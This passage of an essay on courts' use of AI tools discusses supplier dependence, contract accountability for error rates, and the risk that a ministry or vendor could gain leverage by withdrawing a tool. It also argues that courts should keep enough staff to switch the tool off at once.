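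Judges can still depend on suppliers when their court refuses to buy a tool. In Quebec, where no approved tool exists, a judge who uses AI for a permitted task must make sure herself that the settings prevent the company from training on what she enters. She has no bargaining power, and the company can change its terms overnight. A court that buys for all its judges can at least negotiate.

It can also make the supplier answer for faults. Quebec's rule that nobody may blame the tool is right when applied to the judge's responsibility to the parties, because a tenant should not have to pursue a software company to correct a judgment. The rule should not prevent the court from holding the company to a promised error rate, or from asking administrators why they bought a product they had not tested.

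Who can withdraw a tool matters as much as who chooses it. A ministry could stop paying for it after a run of rulings against the government, or a company could discontinue the model. If judges rely on the tool for hundreds of files a week, even the threat of losing it would give either of them influence over the court. The court may also need to switch the tool off at once when somebody finds a serious error. It can do so only if it has kept enough clerks, and enough judges used to reading whole files, to hold the next morning's hearings without it.
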